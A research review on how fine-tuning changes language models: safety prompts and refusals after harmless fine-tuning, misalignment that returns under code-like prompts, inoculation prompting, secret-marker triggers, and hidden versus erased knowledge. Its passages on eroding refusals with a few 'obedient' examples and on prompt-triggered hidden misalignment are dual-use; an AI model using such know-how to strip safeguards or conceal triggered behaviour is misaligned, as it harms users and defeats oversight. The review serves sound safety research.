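Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, studied this using safety prompts. They took chat models that already refused harmful requests, fine-tuned them on harmless tasks, and checked whether they still refused. Their main experiment trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K math problems. Some runs used a plain template with little more than role markers. Others added Meta's recommended safety prompt for Llama 2, an instruction to be as helpful as possible while being safe.

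The safety test used 400 harmful requests that a model should refuse. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and replies rated 5 counted as unsafe. The results for the fine-tuned models are averages over three training runs.

| Prompt in training | Prompt in use | Mathematics correct (%) | Unsafe replies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | Plain | 20.3 | 2.8 |
| No fine-tuning | Safety | 6.5 | 0.0 |
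| Plain | Plain | 33.4 | 11.0 |
| Safety | Safety | 33.5 | 18.1 |
| Safety | Plain | 31.6 | 6.8 |
| Plain | Safety | 30.0 | 1.1 |

Developers usually use the same prompt during and after training, because a change might lower scores on the task. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, this gave the best mathematics scores but also many more unsafe replies. Using the safety prompt throughout led to more unsafe replies than never using it, although the same prompt had prevented all of them before fine-tuning. Lyu and colleagues therefore propose leaving the safety prompt out of training and adding it only when people use the model. This method, which they call "Pure Tuning, Safe Testing", cut the share of unsafe replies to 1.1 per cent.

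The model trained with the safety prompt gave fewer unsafe replies without the prompt than with it. The prompt seems to have become part of the model's cue to answer whatever the user asked, since removing it should have made little difference if the model had only learned to ignore it.

### Why the mismatch helps

Every mathematics question in the training set was harmless, so the right response was always to answer it. Training with the safety prompt before each question made the model more likely to give a direct answer after that exact prompt. Training without the safety prompt did not directly adjust how the model responded to it, and the prompt kept much of its earlier effect.

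*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) gives a way of writing this down. Let T(M, C) be how strongly a model M shows some trait in a context C, such as a particular system prompt. The effect of fine-tuning in that context is then:

effect in C = T(fine-tuned model, C) − T(starting model, C)

The same fine-tuned model may show a different effect depending on the prompt used in the test. In the table above, training with the safety prompt raised the share of unsafe replies by 18.1 points when the test included that prompt and by 4.1 points when it did not. Training with the plain template raised the share by 8.3 points under that template and by 1.1 points under the safety prompt. In both cases, the increase was larger under the prompt used in training.

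However, a different template helps only if it contains something that still makes the model refuse. Lyu and colleagues also tested a template from Alpaca, a general instruction-tuning set. This template puts a short description of the task before each request but has no safety instructions. The model trained with the plain template gave unsafe replies 20.5 per cent of the time under the Alpaca template, compared with 11.0 per cent under the plain one. Before fine-tuning, the rate under the Alpaca template was 4.8 per cent.

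If a model was trained with one safety prompt, switching to a different one may not be enough. Lyu and colleagues tried two alternative system prompts on such a model, and a noticeable loss of safety remained. But when they put an example of a refused request before the user's message, the share of unsafe responses fell from 18.1 to 1.6 per cent. An example may work better than an instruction because it shows the model what to do, but the experiment didn't isolate the reason, and the researchers say their understanding of the method "remains quite limited".

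### What it costs on the task

For a model trained with the plain template, adding the safety prompt at test time lowered the mathematics score by 3.4 points, from 33.4 to 30.0 per cent. Fine-tuning had raised the score by 13.1 points under the plain template, so the model kept about three-quarters of that gain. The drop was larger with other training templates. A model trained with the Alpaca template in chat form scored 33.1 per cent when tested with the same template and 21.8 per cent with the safety prompt.

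Adding the safety prompt also lowered the starting model's score, from 20.3 to 6.5 per cent. The scoring program required an exact match with the correct result, so part of this drop may come from how the answers were written. Comparing only the two scores with the safety prompt, 6.5 and 30.0 per cent, would therefore exaggerate how much mathematics the model had learned.

Results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo were similar, but the mathematics score dropped less. With the safety prompt in both training and use, 27.0 per cent of its replies to the harmful requests were unsafe and its mathematics score was 73.1 per cent. With the prompt only in use, the figures were 4.5 and 72.4 per cent. Without any safety prompt, the unsafe share fell from 27.3 to 22.8 per cent after fine-tuning, so the main damage was to the effect of the safety prompt.

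In the experiment closest to domain fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on ChatDoctor, a set of medical conversations. The share of unsafe responses was 3.8 per cent when the safety prompt was used both during and after training, and 1.5 per cent when it was used only afterwards. The starting model scored 1.1 per cent with the same prompt. The medical score was the same under both procedures. Leaving the prompt out of training helped less than it did with mathematics because the medical training did less damage to safety.

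On OpenOrca, a broad set of requests and answers, the mismatch even improved the task score. A model trained and used with the safety prompt scored 53.0 per cent on the easier ARC science questions, while a model given the prompt only in use scored 66.0 per cent. The share of unsafe replies was 21.5 per cent for the first model and 2.5 per cent for the second. Each model was trained only once, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that the random seed can change the conclusion of such a comparison. However, the 19-point gap in unsafe replies is large.

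### Stopping early or adding refusals

Stopping training earlier did not give the same benefit. In the runs that used one template throughout, mathematics scores and unsafe replies generally rose together, so an earlier model was safer but worse at the task. When the templates differed, the share of unsafe replies stayed low all through training.

Lyu and colleagues also added 2,483 harmful requests with safe replies to the mathematics data. This almost eliminated unsafe replies to test requests in a similar style, but worked less well on 100 requests that began like mathematics problems. When the safety prompt was used in both training and testing, the added examples reduced the unsafe share on these 100 requests from 38 to 12 per cent. When the prompt was used only in testing, the share was 5 per cent without the examples and 4 per cent with them. The examples taught the model to refuse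 requests that looked like them, but requests resembling the mathematics data could still trigger the habit of answering.

The opposite approach deliberately ties the desired behaviour to a template. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) groups the mismatch method with one called BEA, which puts a secret marker in the system prompt of the safety examples during fine-tuning. The developer then includes the marker whenever people use the model, to trigger the safe answers.

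### A safety reminder doesn't always work

Later results suggest that adding a safety prompt after training helps some models much more than others. *SaLoRA* (2025) fine-tuned four chat models on Alpaca with LoRA and then added a safety reminder to each request. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe reply, with LoRA at rank 16.

| Model | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning, with reminder (%) |
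|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 | 23.7 | 11.7 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0 | 15.7 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4 | 11.7 | 10.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8 | 82.5 | 79.6 |

The reminder halved the share of unsafe replies in the two Llama 2 models but hardly changed it in the other two. Lyu and colleagues had used the same kind of reminder after mathematics training, and only 0.2 per cent of their Llama 2 model's replies were then unsafe. The training data may explain the difference. Alpaca's general requests resemble the harmful test requests more than arithmetic does, so training on them could do damage that carries over to new templates. The two studies also used different test requests and judges. The SaLoRA paper attributes the incomplete recovery to lasting damage to the models' safety.

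*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) argues that training for reasoning, medicine or finance mostly masks a model's safety behaviour. How well a later safety prompt works may depend on whether training masked the behaviour or damaged it.

According to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), a model specialised in computer security passed 54.3 per cent of a set of safety tests without a system prompt and 93.0 per cent with one borrowed from a related model. Changing the prompt therefore affected the pass rate, but the comparison doesn't include a version trained with the borrowed prompt, so it doesn't show that a mismatch between the training prompt and the later one was the cause.

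*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that ordinary drift during harmless fine-tuning was still enough to substantially disrupt refusals. Choosing training data that conflicted less with the model's safety training reduced the disruption but did not prevent it.

### Unwanted behaviour that returns with the training format

A behaviour can depend on the training prompt, so a model that stops showing it under the usual test prompts may not have lost it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of ordinary conversations and programs with security flaws. Earlier research had found that training only on such programs made models give harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions.

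The mixed data appeared to prevent misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4 per cent of the answers were misaligned. The researchers then asked the same questions with a system prompt that required answers to be written as Python strings. With only 20 per cent insecure code in the training set, 22.3 per cent of the answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they trained the model on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations. Prompts resembling code still brought back the misaligned answers.

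Some developers use this dependence deliberately, in a method called inoculation prompting. Suppose all the answers in a training set are in Spanish, but the developer wants the model to learn only their content. The developer can add an instruction to write in Spanish to every training prompt. Like ProMoT's soft prompt, the instruction produces the unwanted trait, so the model doesn't have to learn it in training. A second paper whose title begins *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) suggests that the trained model may then show the trait only when a cue in the prompt triggers it.

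A trained behaviour can be triggered by more prompts than the developer intended. Dubiński and colleagues found that system prompts similar in form to the training instruction could trigger the unwanted behaviour, even if they had the opposite meaning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which tied unsafe behaviour to an invented marker, also found that negating the training instruction often failed to prevent the behaviour. Replacing the marker with English synonyms often failed to prevent it too, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. Developers therefore can't reliably tell from a new prompt's meaning whether it will bring back a trained behaviour.

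### Overlooking text that the user supplied

A chat template can interfere with an ability even without a safety prompt or any specialist training. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested how well models find information in text supplied by the user. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in a long, irrelevant document, then asked a question that the sentence answered. They put the sentence at 20 positions in documents of 20 lengths and measured recall, the share of the sentence's key words that appeared in the reply.

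With the chat template, six of the eight instruction-tuned models tested (7 to 27 billion parameters) had lower recall than their pretrained-only versions. Removing the template raised recall in all eight, usually by less than five points. The largest difference was in a model that had scored 100 per cent before instruction tuning. Afterwards it scored 84.7 per cent with the template and 99.3 per cent without it. Both of the later scores came from the same parameters, so instruction tuning had not erased the model's ability to find the sentence.

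Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' attention. Before producing each token, a language model assigns each earlier token a weight that controls how much information it takes from that token. Many units, called attention heads, do this in parallel. In each model, they examined a head that gave a lot of weight to the user's text. Adding the chat template shifted weight from that text to the tokens marked as part of the assistant's reply.

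This shift appeared even in models that found every hidden sentence in documents of up to 4,000 tokens, so it doesn't always cause an error. To test whether it contributed to the errors, the researchers reduced the weight of everything except the user's text:

new weight of a user token = old weight / Z

new weight of any other token = α × old weight / Z

Here α is between 0 and 1, and Z makes the weights add up to 1 again. If the user's text has 60 per cent of the weight and α is 0.5, the other 40 per cent shrinks to 20, and the user's share becomes 60/80, or 75 per cent.

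They applied this to selected heads in two Llama 2 models. Recall in Llama-2-13B-Chat rose from 92.1 to 93.8 per cent. It was 95.8 per cent without the template, so the change recovered a little under half of the loss. On DROP, which requires calculations with facts from a passage, the same model's score fell from 46.2 to 45.8 per cent. The researchers chose α by its results on the hidden-sentence test, which slightly favours that test. They accept that attention may not be the full explanation, and the partial recovery supports this.

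### Marking the requests that depend on supplied text

A model doesn't need to rely on a passage if it learned the answer in earlier training. Wang and colleagues suspected that instruction-tuning data contains many such examples, and that they teach models to give the user's text too little weight. They scored each training reply by how much of the attention in a small model, TinyLlama, went to the user's text as the model processed the reply. Using a threshold of 0.6, they classed only 10 to 23 per cent of the requests in three popular training sets as dependent on that text.

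Their remedy adds a special marker to those requests during instruction tuning, and users can add the same marker when they want the model to rely on a document. The table compares ordinary instruction tuning with the marker method for Llama-2-7B. SQuAD contains questions about passages, and MT-Bench uses GPT-4 to rate general answers out of ten.

| Training set | Hidden-sentence recall (%) | SQuAD (%) | MT-Bench |
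|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 33.8 → 70.1 | 76.8 → 79.1 | 6.49 → 5.74 |
| UltraChat | 98.5 → 97.3 | 83.8 → 85.8 | 5.71 → 5.81 |
| WizardLM | 73.8 → 92.5 | 82.9 → 83.1 | 5.78 → 6.23 |

Across three models and three training sets, SQuAD scores rose in all nine cases, by up to 2.9 points. MT-Bench ratings fell in three of the nine, so Wang and colleagues' claim that the method does not compromise general instruction-following is somewhat too strong. However, they used the marker in every test, and a user could leave it off for ordinary requests. They also warn that a model may associate the marker with other features of the selected examples, such as their style.

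Domain fine-tuning could create a similar bias. A medical model trained mostly on exam questions learns to answer from memory, and might then rely too little on a patient's notes. Wang and colleagues did not test specialised models, so this is a guess.

### Chess in one block or turn by turn

Another group of researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to choose chess moves and found that the prompt's layout still mattered afterwards. Some prompts gave the game so far as one block of standard notation, while others split it into separate messages, with the user and the assistant alternating moves. Both layouts contained the information needed to choose the next move.

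Before fine-tuning, the model chose an illegal move about 5 per cent of the time with the best prompts and over 25 per cent with the worst. The researchers then trained a separate copy with each prompt and tested it with that prompt. The copies that received the game in one block became very similar and often chose the same moves. The copies trained turn by turn made more illegal moves and agreed less with the others. Differences in the quality of the legal moves were less clear.

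Training and testing used the same prompt here, so a mismatch cannot explain the gap. The researchers suggest that turn-by-turn training failed to activate the chess ability that the model used with the other layout. A fine-tuned model may therefore score lower than the same starting model would have if trained with a better layout.

In the safety and hidden-sentence experiments, changing the template recovered a behaviour without further training, but the same model still did worse with the old template. A developer who recovers a behaviour this way has to make sure that people use the new prompt, or test the model with the other prompts they are likely to use.

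## Experiments that separate hidden knowledge from erased knowledge

Changing the chat template sometimes brings back a behaviour that fine-tuning seemed to have removed. When no prompt brings it back, the scores alone can't show whether training erased the ability or only made it hard to reach. To find out which, some researchers have compared the probabilities a model gives to the same fact in different forms, retrained a model briefly to see what returned, or edited its parameters.

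### The same fact with and without an instruction

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, put each test item in two forms and defined a probability for each:

knowledge probability = P(y | x)

instruction probability = P(y^c | c, x)

The vertical bar means "given". Here x is a plain piece of text, y is its natural continuation, c is an instruction, and y^c is the answer it asks for. If x is "The capital city of Japan is", then y is "Tokyo". If c lists four numbered cities, with Tokyo as number 4, and asks for the right one, then y^c is "4". A model that still assigns a high probability to "Tokyo" but no longer to "4" has kept the fact but has trouble giving it in the required way. CapTrack similarly separates ability from execution, but it uses different tests for each.

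Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on six tasks in turn, including summarising meetings, completing Python code and answering science questions. They tested it on four general multiple-choice sets and took the most probable candidate answer as the model's choice. By the end, average accuracy had fallen by 10.2 points in the instruction form but risen by 1.9 points in the plain form. They conclude that the model did worse because it had become worse at following instructions, not because it had lost knowledge.

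But the two forms differ in other ways. In the instruction form, the model has to match the answer with a letter or number, so a bias towards one label could lower the score. In another task, the plain form asks for the last word in a list, while the instruction form asks for that word in Spanish. A model that had forgotten some Spanish would fail only in the instruction form. The results are therefore good evidence that the model kept most of the facts tested, but weaker evidence about why it stopped giving them as answers.

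Worked examples in the prompt made matters worse. Average accuracy with them was 14.7 points lower than without them.

### Adding an instruction vector

When a model reads several worked examples, some of its attention heads carry information about what the task is. To find these heads, researchers first show the model examples with shuffled answers, which usually lead it to a wrong reply. They then replace one head's output with its average output after correct examples and measure how much this helps:

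effect of a head = P(right answer, output replaced) − P(right answer, output unchanged)

Jiang and colleagues used ten attention heads that earlier research had identified. They averaged each head's output over prompts with ten correct examples of a task, then added the ten averages together. They call the resulting list of numbers the instruction vector for that task. Adding it to the model's internal state at the last token of a prompt gives the model information about the task without using words.

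They tried this on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, after the model had trained on all six tasks.

| Help given to the fine-tuned model | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Ten worked examples in the prompt | 15 |
| Instruction vector from the fine-tuned model | 47 |
| Instruction vector from the original model | 49 |

Guessing would score about 20 per cent, so a score of 3 per cent suggests that the model rarely gave an answer in a usable form. The vector was the same for every question, so it couldn't contain the individual answers. If it had only made the model answer with a letter, the score would have been about 20 per cent, so the improvement beyond that must have come from information still in the fine-tuned model.

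The vector supplied something that the model was not producing in response to the prompt, so this recovery doesn't mean that the model could still follow the instruction by itself. The fine-tuned model could apparently still represent the task, since a vector from its own heads worked almost as well as one from the original model. But the researchers calculated the vectors only from prompts that the model had answered correctly. They infer that fine-tuning mostly adds specialised patterns that override older skills without erasing them. They acknowledge that this is a broad conclusion to draw from one model, and they report the recovery for only one task.

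They also used the vector during training, adding it at full strength at first, then phasing it out, with a penalty that kept the model's answers close to those it gave with the vector. Average accuracy on the general tests was 54.8 per cent with this method, 48.7 without it and 52.8 before fine-tuning. The score on the new tasks barely changed. As with ProMoT, this result doesn't show what the ordinary fine-tuned model had kept.

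Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) extended the work to four models in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*. They trained each model on a series of classification tasks, a series of writing tasks, or a mixture, and then tested it on four general tasks. The table gives the average change in points when the test prompts contained no worked examples.

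| Model | After classification | After writing | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | −4.5 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | +2.4 | −5.1 | +4.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | −5.2 | −10.7 | −10.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | −0.8 | −5.2 | −1.2 |

The same data improved one model and harmed another. Scores also rose and fell during training. On a test of counting objects, Llama-2-7B-Chat's score fell to 67 per cent of its starting value after two writing tasks, then rose to 122 per cent after two more. The ability probably hadn't disappeared, since it returned so quickly. But the score ended above where it began, so the later tasks may also have taught the model something useful, such as how to give a short answer. Jiang and colleagues attribute most forgetting to the model activating the wrong internal function for a task, rather than to training overwriting the right one.

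### A recovery test with invented people

If a model regains a real medical fact after some retraining, it is hard to tell whether the fact was hidden or the retraining data taught it again, directly or through related facts. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* by using invented facts.

They made up 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a work city. They then trained a new language model in three stages:

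1. The model read biographies of 100,000 of these people, with sentences such as "Curtis Chase Emley recognizes his birth anniversary on May 28, 1952."
2. It practised answering questions about people from the same group, such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?" This taught it to use facts it had already stored.
3. It trained on questions and answers about 20,000 new people, so it had to learn new facts.

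In the third stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent within the first 150 of 62,500 training steps. At 48 questions per step, the model had seen only about 6 per cent of the new facts by then.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the old facts were still there by retraining copies of the model saved at different points in training. They retrained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions and answers, then tested it on the other half. The invented people's details were random, except for the work city, which depends on the employer, so relearning Curtis Emley's birthday could not help the model work out anyone else's. A model that had lost the facts would score close to zero on the other half.

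Copies of the model from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100 per cent, and the copy from the end of training recovered to 96 per cent. The recovery test was also stricter, because it required the whole answer to be right, while the figures for the fall in accuracy counted only the first token. This is strong evidence that the model had kept nearly all the old facts even when it failed to give them.

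Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting and define it with three sets of data. A contains the old facts, B the new ones, and A′ further examples that share no facts with either. Forgetting is spurious if both of these statements hold:

loss on A after training on B ≫ loss on A before training on B

loss on A after training on B, then A′ = loss on A before training on B

Recovery was 96 per cent, so the second statement is only approximately true, and the model may have truly lost a few per cent of the facts.

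Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply stored knowledge to a task. Format specialisation alone cannot explain it, because the questions about old and new people had the same form. They write performance as the sum of task alignment and knowledge. A product would fit their results better, since accuracy was only about 10 per cent once alignment was gone, even though knowledge was nearly complete.

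### Which layers changed

Zheng and colleagues then compared the directions in which each stage of training had moved the model's parameters. The first 150 steps of training on the new people moved the parameters within nearly the same space as the earlier question practice. Accuracy on the old questions collapsed during these steps, so the researchers conclude that the steps undid what the practice had taught. Later steps moved the parameters in nearly perpendicular directions. This was clearest in the bottom layers, which process the text first, and in the input embeddings, the table that converts each token into a list of numbers.

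If changes in these parts cause the forgetting, preventing them should reduce it. The researchers therefore froze the input embeddings and the bottom layers during training on the new people. They compared this with mixing some of the old questions into the new data.

| Training on the new people | Old questions correct (%) | New questions correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| Bottom seven layers frozen, with early stopping | 44.2 | 99.9 |
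| 20% of the old data added | 76.9 | 99.9 |
| 50% of the old data added | 80.6 | 99.9 |

Freezing the bottom layers prevented little more than a third of the loss, so those layers seem to be only part of the cause. Freezing still worked better than the other methods tested that did not store old data. The best of those other methods reached 22.6 per cent accuracy on the old questions while staying above 99 per cent on the new ones.

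The effect was weak when each new task involved only 20 or 200 people, perhaps because the model could learn so few facts without changing much, but it reappeared with 2,000 people. A small domain training set may therefore not cause this kind of forgetting.

Zheng and colleagues also found a rapid recovery in a real chat model. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that recast it as a completely obedient assistant lowered its safety score from 100 per cent to zero. Fine-tuning it on ten refusals of harmful requests then raised the score to about 99 per cent. This is weaker evidence of hidden ability than the biographies provide, because refusing is a single behaviour that ten examples might teach afresh, whereas no number of examples about other people could teach the model the birthday of someone they don't mention.

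### Forgetting that partly reverses itself

Zheng and colleagues needed old data to recover the old facts. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where a model recovers old facts while training only on new ones.

They trained small language models on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. They split the possible answers for each attribute in half, so that people in A had cities and employers from one half and people in B had theirs from the other. They then fine-tuned the models on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half.

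Recall of the facts about A went through three phases, which Palit and colleagues call collapse, recovery and erosion. In the version closest to an ordinary language model, recall fell from 100 to 53 per cent by step 30, rose to 93 per cent, and then slowly declined to 75 per cent. When the new answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly to 94 per cent after 1,000 steps, without an initial collapse.

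A simpler version of the model, without some of the usual layers, fell to 12 per cent accuracy on the facts about A at its lowest point. Yet for 86 per cent of those facts, it still ranked the correct answer above every other answer from A's half. Most of its errors came from ranking an answer from B's half above the correct one.

### Why the old facts move together

To explain the collapse, Palit and colleagues built a minimal model in which each fact has a key and a value. The key stands for the question, such as a person's name and "hometown", and the value is the answer. All keys have a common part, as questions about hometowns do, and a part of their own:

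key = √α × common part + √(1 − α) × own part

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the keys have in common. The model converts each key into a representation, a list of numbers from which it reads off the answer. When training corrects the model on a new fact, it also moves the representation of every other fact with a similar key. The own parts of different keys are random and barely overlap, so any two keys overlap by about α. For every old fact, this gives approximately:

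dh/dt = −α × (mean error on new facts)

Here h is the old fact's representation and t is training time, so dh/dt is the speed and direction in which the representation moves. The error on a new fact is the direction of change in its representation that would raise the loss most steeply, and the minus sign means training moves in the opposite direction. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old representations move at the same speed and in the same direction.

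The mean error is large at first because all the new answers come from the same half. Each new fact shifts probability towards that half, and the shifts add up. When the new answers come from both halves, the shifts mostly cancel.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the correct answer, "Boston", a score of 8. The best rival in the same half scores 5, and the best answer in the other half scores 4. If the shift adds 6 to every answer in the other half, that half's best answer rises to 10 and the model chooses it. "Boston" still beats the rival in its own half by three points, and subtracting the shift would make it the model's answer again.

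Palit and colleagues ran this subtraction on the trained language models. For each attribute, they removed the average change in the answer scores over all the facts about A. At the lowest point, this raised recall in the fuller version from 53 to 99 per cent. The shared shift was therefore necessary for the collapse, though changes specific to each fact also helped make some answers wrong.

The shift builds up much faster than the model learns individual facts. With n new facts, each fact's own error affects that fact's representation with a weight of 1/n, while the error shared by all the facts has a weight of α. With 128 new facts and α at 0.5, as in the minimal model, the shared error has 64 times the weight.

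### Why they move back

Recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales each representation to a fixed length. Suppose a representation has a shared part of size 4 and a perpendicular part of size 3 that is specific to one fact. Its total length is 5, so rescaling it to length 1 reduces the specific part to 0.6. If the shared part were only 1, the specific part would be 0.95 after rescaling. A large shared part therefore weakens the information that distinguishes one fact from another.

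Early in training, this weakening is useful. The specific parts of the new facts still favour wrong answers, so making them smaller reduces the error. Once the model starts to learn the new facts individually, their specific parts favour the right answers, and the shift gets in the way. Palit and colleagues show that the shift grows when the following quantity is positive and shrinks when it is negative:

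σ × m_shared − s × m_specific

Here s is the size of the shift and σ is the size of the specific part. The margins m_shared and m_specific measure how much each part favours the right new answers over the model's current predictions. At the start, m_shared is positive and m_specific is negative, so the shift grows. m_shared soon falls to about zero, because the shift can favour one half of the answers over the other but can't separate the answers within a half. When m_specific turns positive, the shift shrinks, and the old facts move back along with the new ones. Without normalisation, the minimal model never recovered the facts about A.

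### The part of the loss that lasts

The recovery is incomplete. Besides the shared shift, each old representation moves a little differently, depending on which new keys resemble its key. Training doesn't reverse these small movements, so they accumulate for as long as the model makes errors on the new facts. When the minimal model got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer for the most similar new key twice as often as the answer for a random new key. The final layer, which turns representations into answers, also remains somewhat biased towards the new answers.

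Preventing the shared shift does not prevent this erosion. When Palit and colleagues blocked the shift throughout training, the minimal model had no collapse, but after 5,000 steps it recalled 45 per cent of the old facts, compared with 51 per cent without the block. Similarly, rehearsing 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the other facts from 17 to 50 per cent, but their final recall only from 54 to 62 per cent.

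### Removing one direction from a real language model

Palit and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 1B, a model of about a billion parameters that had learned its facts from pretraining on ordinary text. Before fine-tuning, it recalled 87 per cent of 422 old facts, such as where a company has its headquarters. They fine-tuned one copy on facts about 250 invented people and another on the manufacturers of real products, using only products whose manufacturer the model did not know.

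They then calculated the update to each of 112 tables of parameters by subtracting its values before fine-tuning from its current values. Each update is a sum of simpler changes, each along a single direction, and the largest should contain most of the shared shift. They subtracted this largest change from every table. As a control, they subtracted a random change of the same size.

| New facts | Training steps | Old facts recalled (%) | After removing the main direction (%) | After removing a random direction (%) |
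|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 |

The training data contained none of the old facts and the edit added no data, so the restored facts must have remained in the parameters. After 400 steps, though, recall with the edit was still 8 to 17 points below its original level, so part of the loss may be lasting here too.

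The edit also removed some of what the model had just learned. After 400 steps, recall of the new facts fell from 90 to 40 per cent for the invented people and from 100 to 66 per cent for the products. But the edit did more than undo part of the training. The edited model recalled 79 per cent of the old facts, whereas the unedited model recalled 72 per cent at the earlier point in training when it also recalled 66 per cent of the product facts.

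Only the copy trained on invented people recovered without the edit. The copy trained on products kept getting worse even after it had learned every product. Palit and colleagues suggest that the shift remained useful there because the kind of product partly indicates the kind of manufacturer. They note that the two sets of facts also differ in other ways and that they tested only one pretrained model. If the explanation is right, medical training may be more like training on the products, since, for instance, the ending of a drug's name often indicates its class. Training for longer would then be a poor way to recover old knowledge.

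This account may not explain what Zheng and colleagues saw. They drew the cities and employers for their old and new people from the same lists. In the experiments by Palit and colleagues, that setup led to slow forgetting without a collapse. Palit and colleagues say only that their shift may be one form of lost task alignment. There is probably more than one way for a model to keep a fact but fail to state it.

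### Small changes inside medical models

In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) ran three medical models, along with general models from the same families, on 100 million tokens of medical papers each and recorded which internal units were active. Each medical model's activity patterns and parameters were close to those of its starting model. Tanwar and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning changes only a small part of a model and largely preserves what was there.

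They also tested whether the models followed a system prompt that told them to put their reasoning between special tags, give the answer in a valid format, and stop after the answer. The table shows the share of replies that followed each instruction, first for the starting model and then for the medical one.

| Medical model | Starting model | Reasoning in tags (%) | Valid answer (%) | Stopped after answer (%) |
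|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-Aloe-8B-Alpha | Llama 3 8B, pretrained only | 0.0 → 89.0 | 94.7 → 99.6 | 1.0 → 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Aloe-Beta-7B | Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained only | 1.7 → 0.6 | 99.1 → 100.0 | 10.5 → 97.9 |
| MediPhi | Phi-3.5-Instruct | 62.0 → 39.5 | 98.4 → 98.3 | 64.1 → 83.2 |

Aloe-Beta met two of the three demands almost every time but almost never used the tags. Its starting model hardly used them either, so medical training did not destroy this ability. Qwen's own instruction-tuned model used them in 99.3 per cent of replies. MediPhi is the only one of the three medical models that began from an instruction-tuned model. It used the tags much less often than its starting model, although their average accuracy on medical tests was about the same (79.3 and 78.9 per cent).

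To show what fine-tuning had contributed, Tanwar and colleagues subtracted it again. They define a "tuning vector" as the medical model's parameters minus the starting model's, and removing it gives back the starting model:

medical − (medical − starting) = starting

The edited model should therefore score the same as the starting model, but the published figures differ. For Llama, average medical accuracy was 25.3 per cent after the subtraction and 69.5 per cent for the starting model. For Phi, the share of replies that stopped after the answer was 86.1 per cent after the subtraction and 64.1 per cent for the starting model. The two sets of runs must have differed in something besides the parameters. If the higher Phi figure is used as the baseline, MediPhi's apparent improvement in stopping becomes a slight decline, so the smaller differences in the table should be interpreted with caution.

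Models with similar parameters can behave differently. Palit and colleagues removed a direction from OLMo that accounted for only about 15 per cent of the squared size of a typical update, and this raised recall from 28 to 77 per cent. A small internal change can therefore hide a lot of knowledge, and the overall similarity of two models can't show whether a particular medical fact has survived.

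### From edited parameters to reworded prompts

These experiments make it plausible that a specialised model has kept knowledge it no longer shows. But someone who rewords a prompt can't retrain the model, remove a direction from its parameters or add numbers to its internal state, and a small change to the parameters may restore a fact that no prompt can recover.

In the 2024 work by Jiang and colleagues, ten worked examples in the prompt raised the fine-tuned model's CommonsenseQA score from 3 to 15 per cent, while an edit using a vector calculated from such examples raised it to 47 per cent. The prompt produced less than a third of the edit's gain, though another prompt might have done better. Familiar wording isn't always enough either. When Zheng and colleagues tested the old facts with the same kind of question that the model had practised on, it still failed on about nine in ten.

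Whether rewording can help may depend on what the model prefers to the right answer. OLMo's recall of old facts rose from 87 to about 93 per cent in the first 30 steps of fine-tuning, before the collapse began. At the start, it got 54 of the 422 facts wrong. For 47 of these, it already ranked the correct answer above the other possible answers but preferred to continue with some other kind of text. All the facts it newly got right were among those 47. The training documents had made it more likely to state an answer, and a prompt that clearly asked for a company or a city might have done the same.

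During the collapse, by contrast, the model ranked other answers of the same kind above the right one. A clearer request for a city would not help a model that already replies with the wrong city. Listing the permitted answers might help, if the list left out those the shift favours. In the simpler model from Palit and colleagues, the correct answer ranked first within A's half for 86 per cent of facts, while free recall was only 12 per cent. Each half had at least 60 possible answers, so guessing could explain very little of this. But whoever wrote such a list would need to know in advance which answers to leave out.

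Invented facts also make the recovery test easier to interpret than a medical version would be. A model can't deduce a random birthday, but it can often work out an exam answer from related facts or by ruling out the other options. Retraining a medical model on half of an exam could therefore teach it something useful for the other half, so a higher score there would not prove that the knowledge had been in the model all along.

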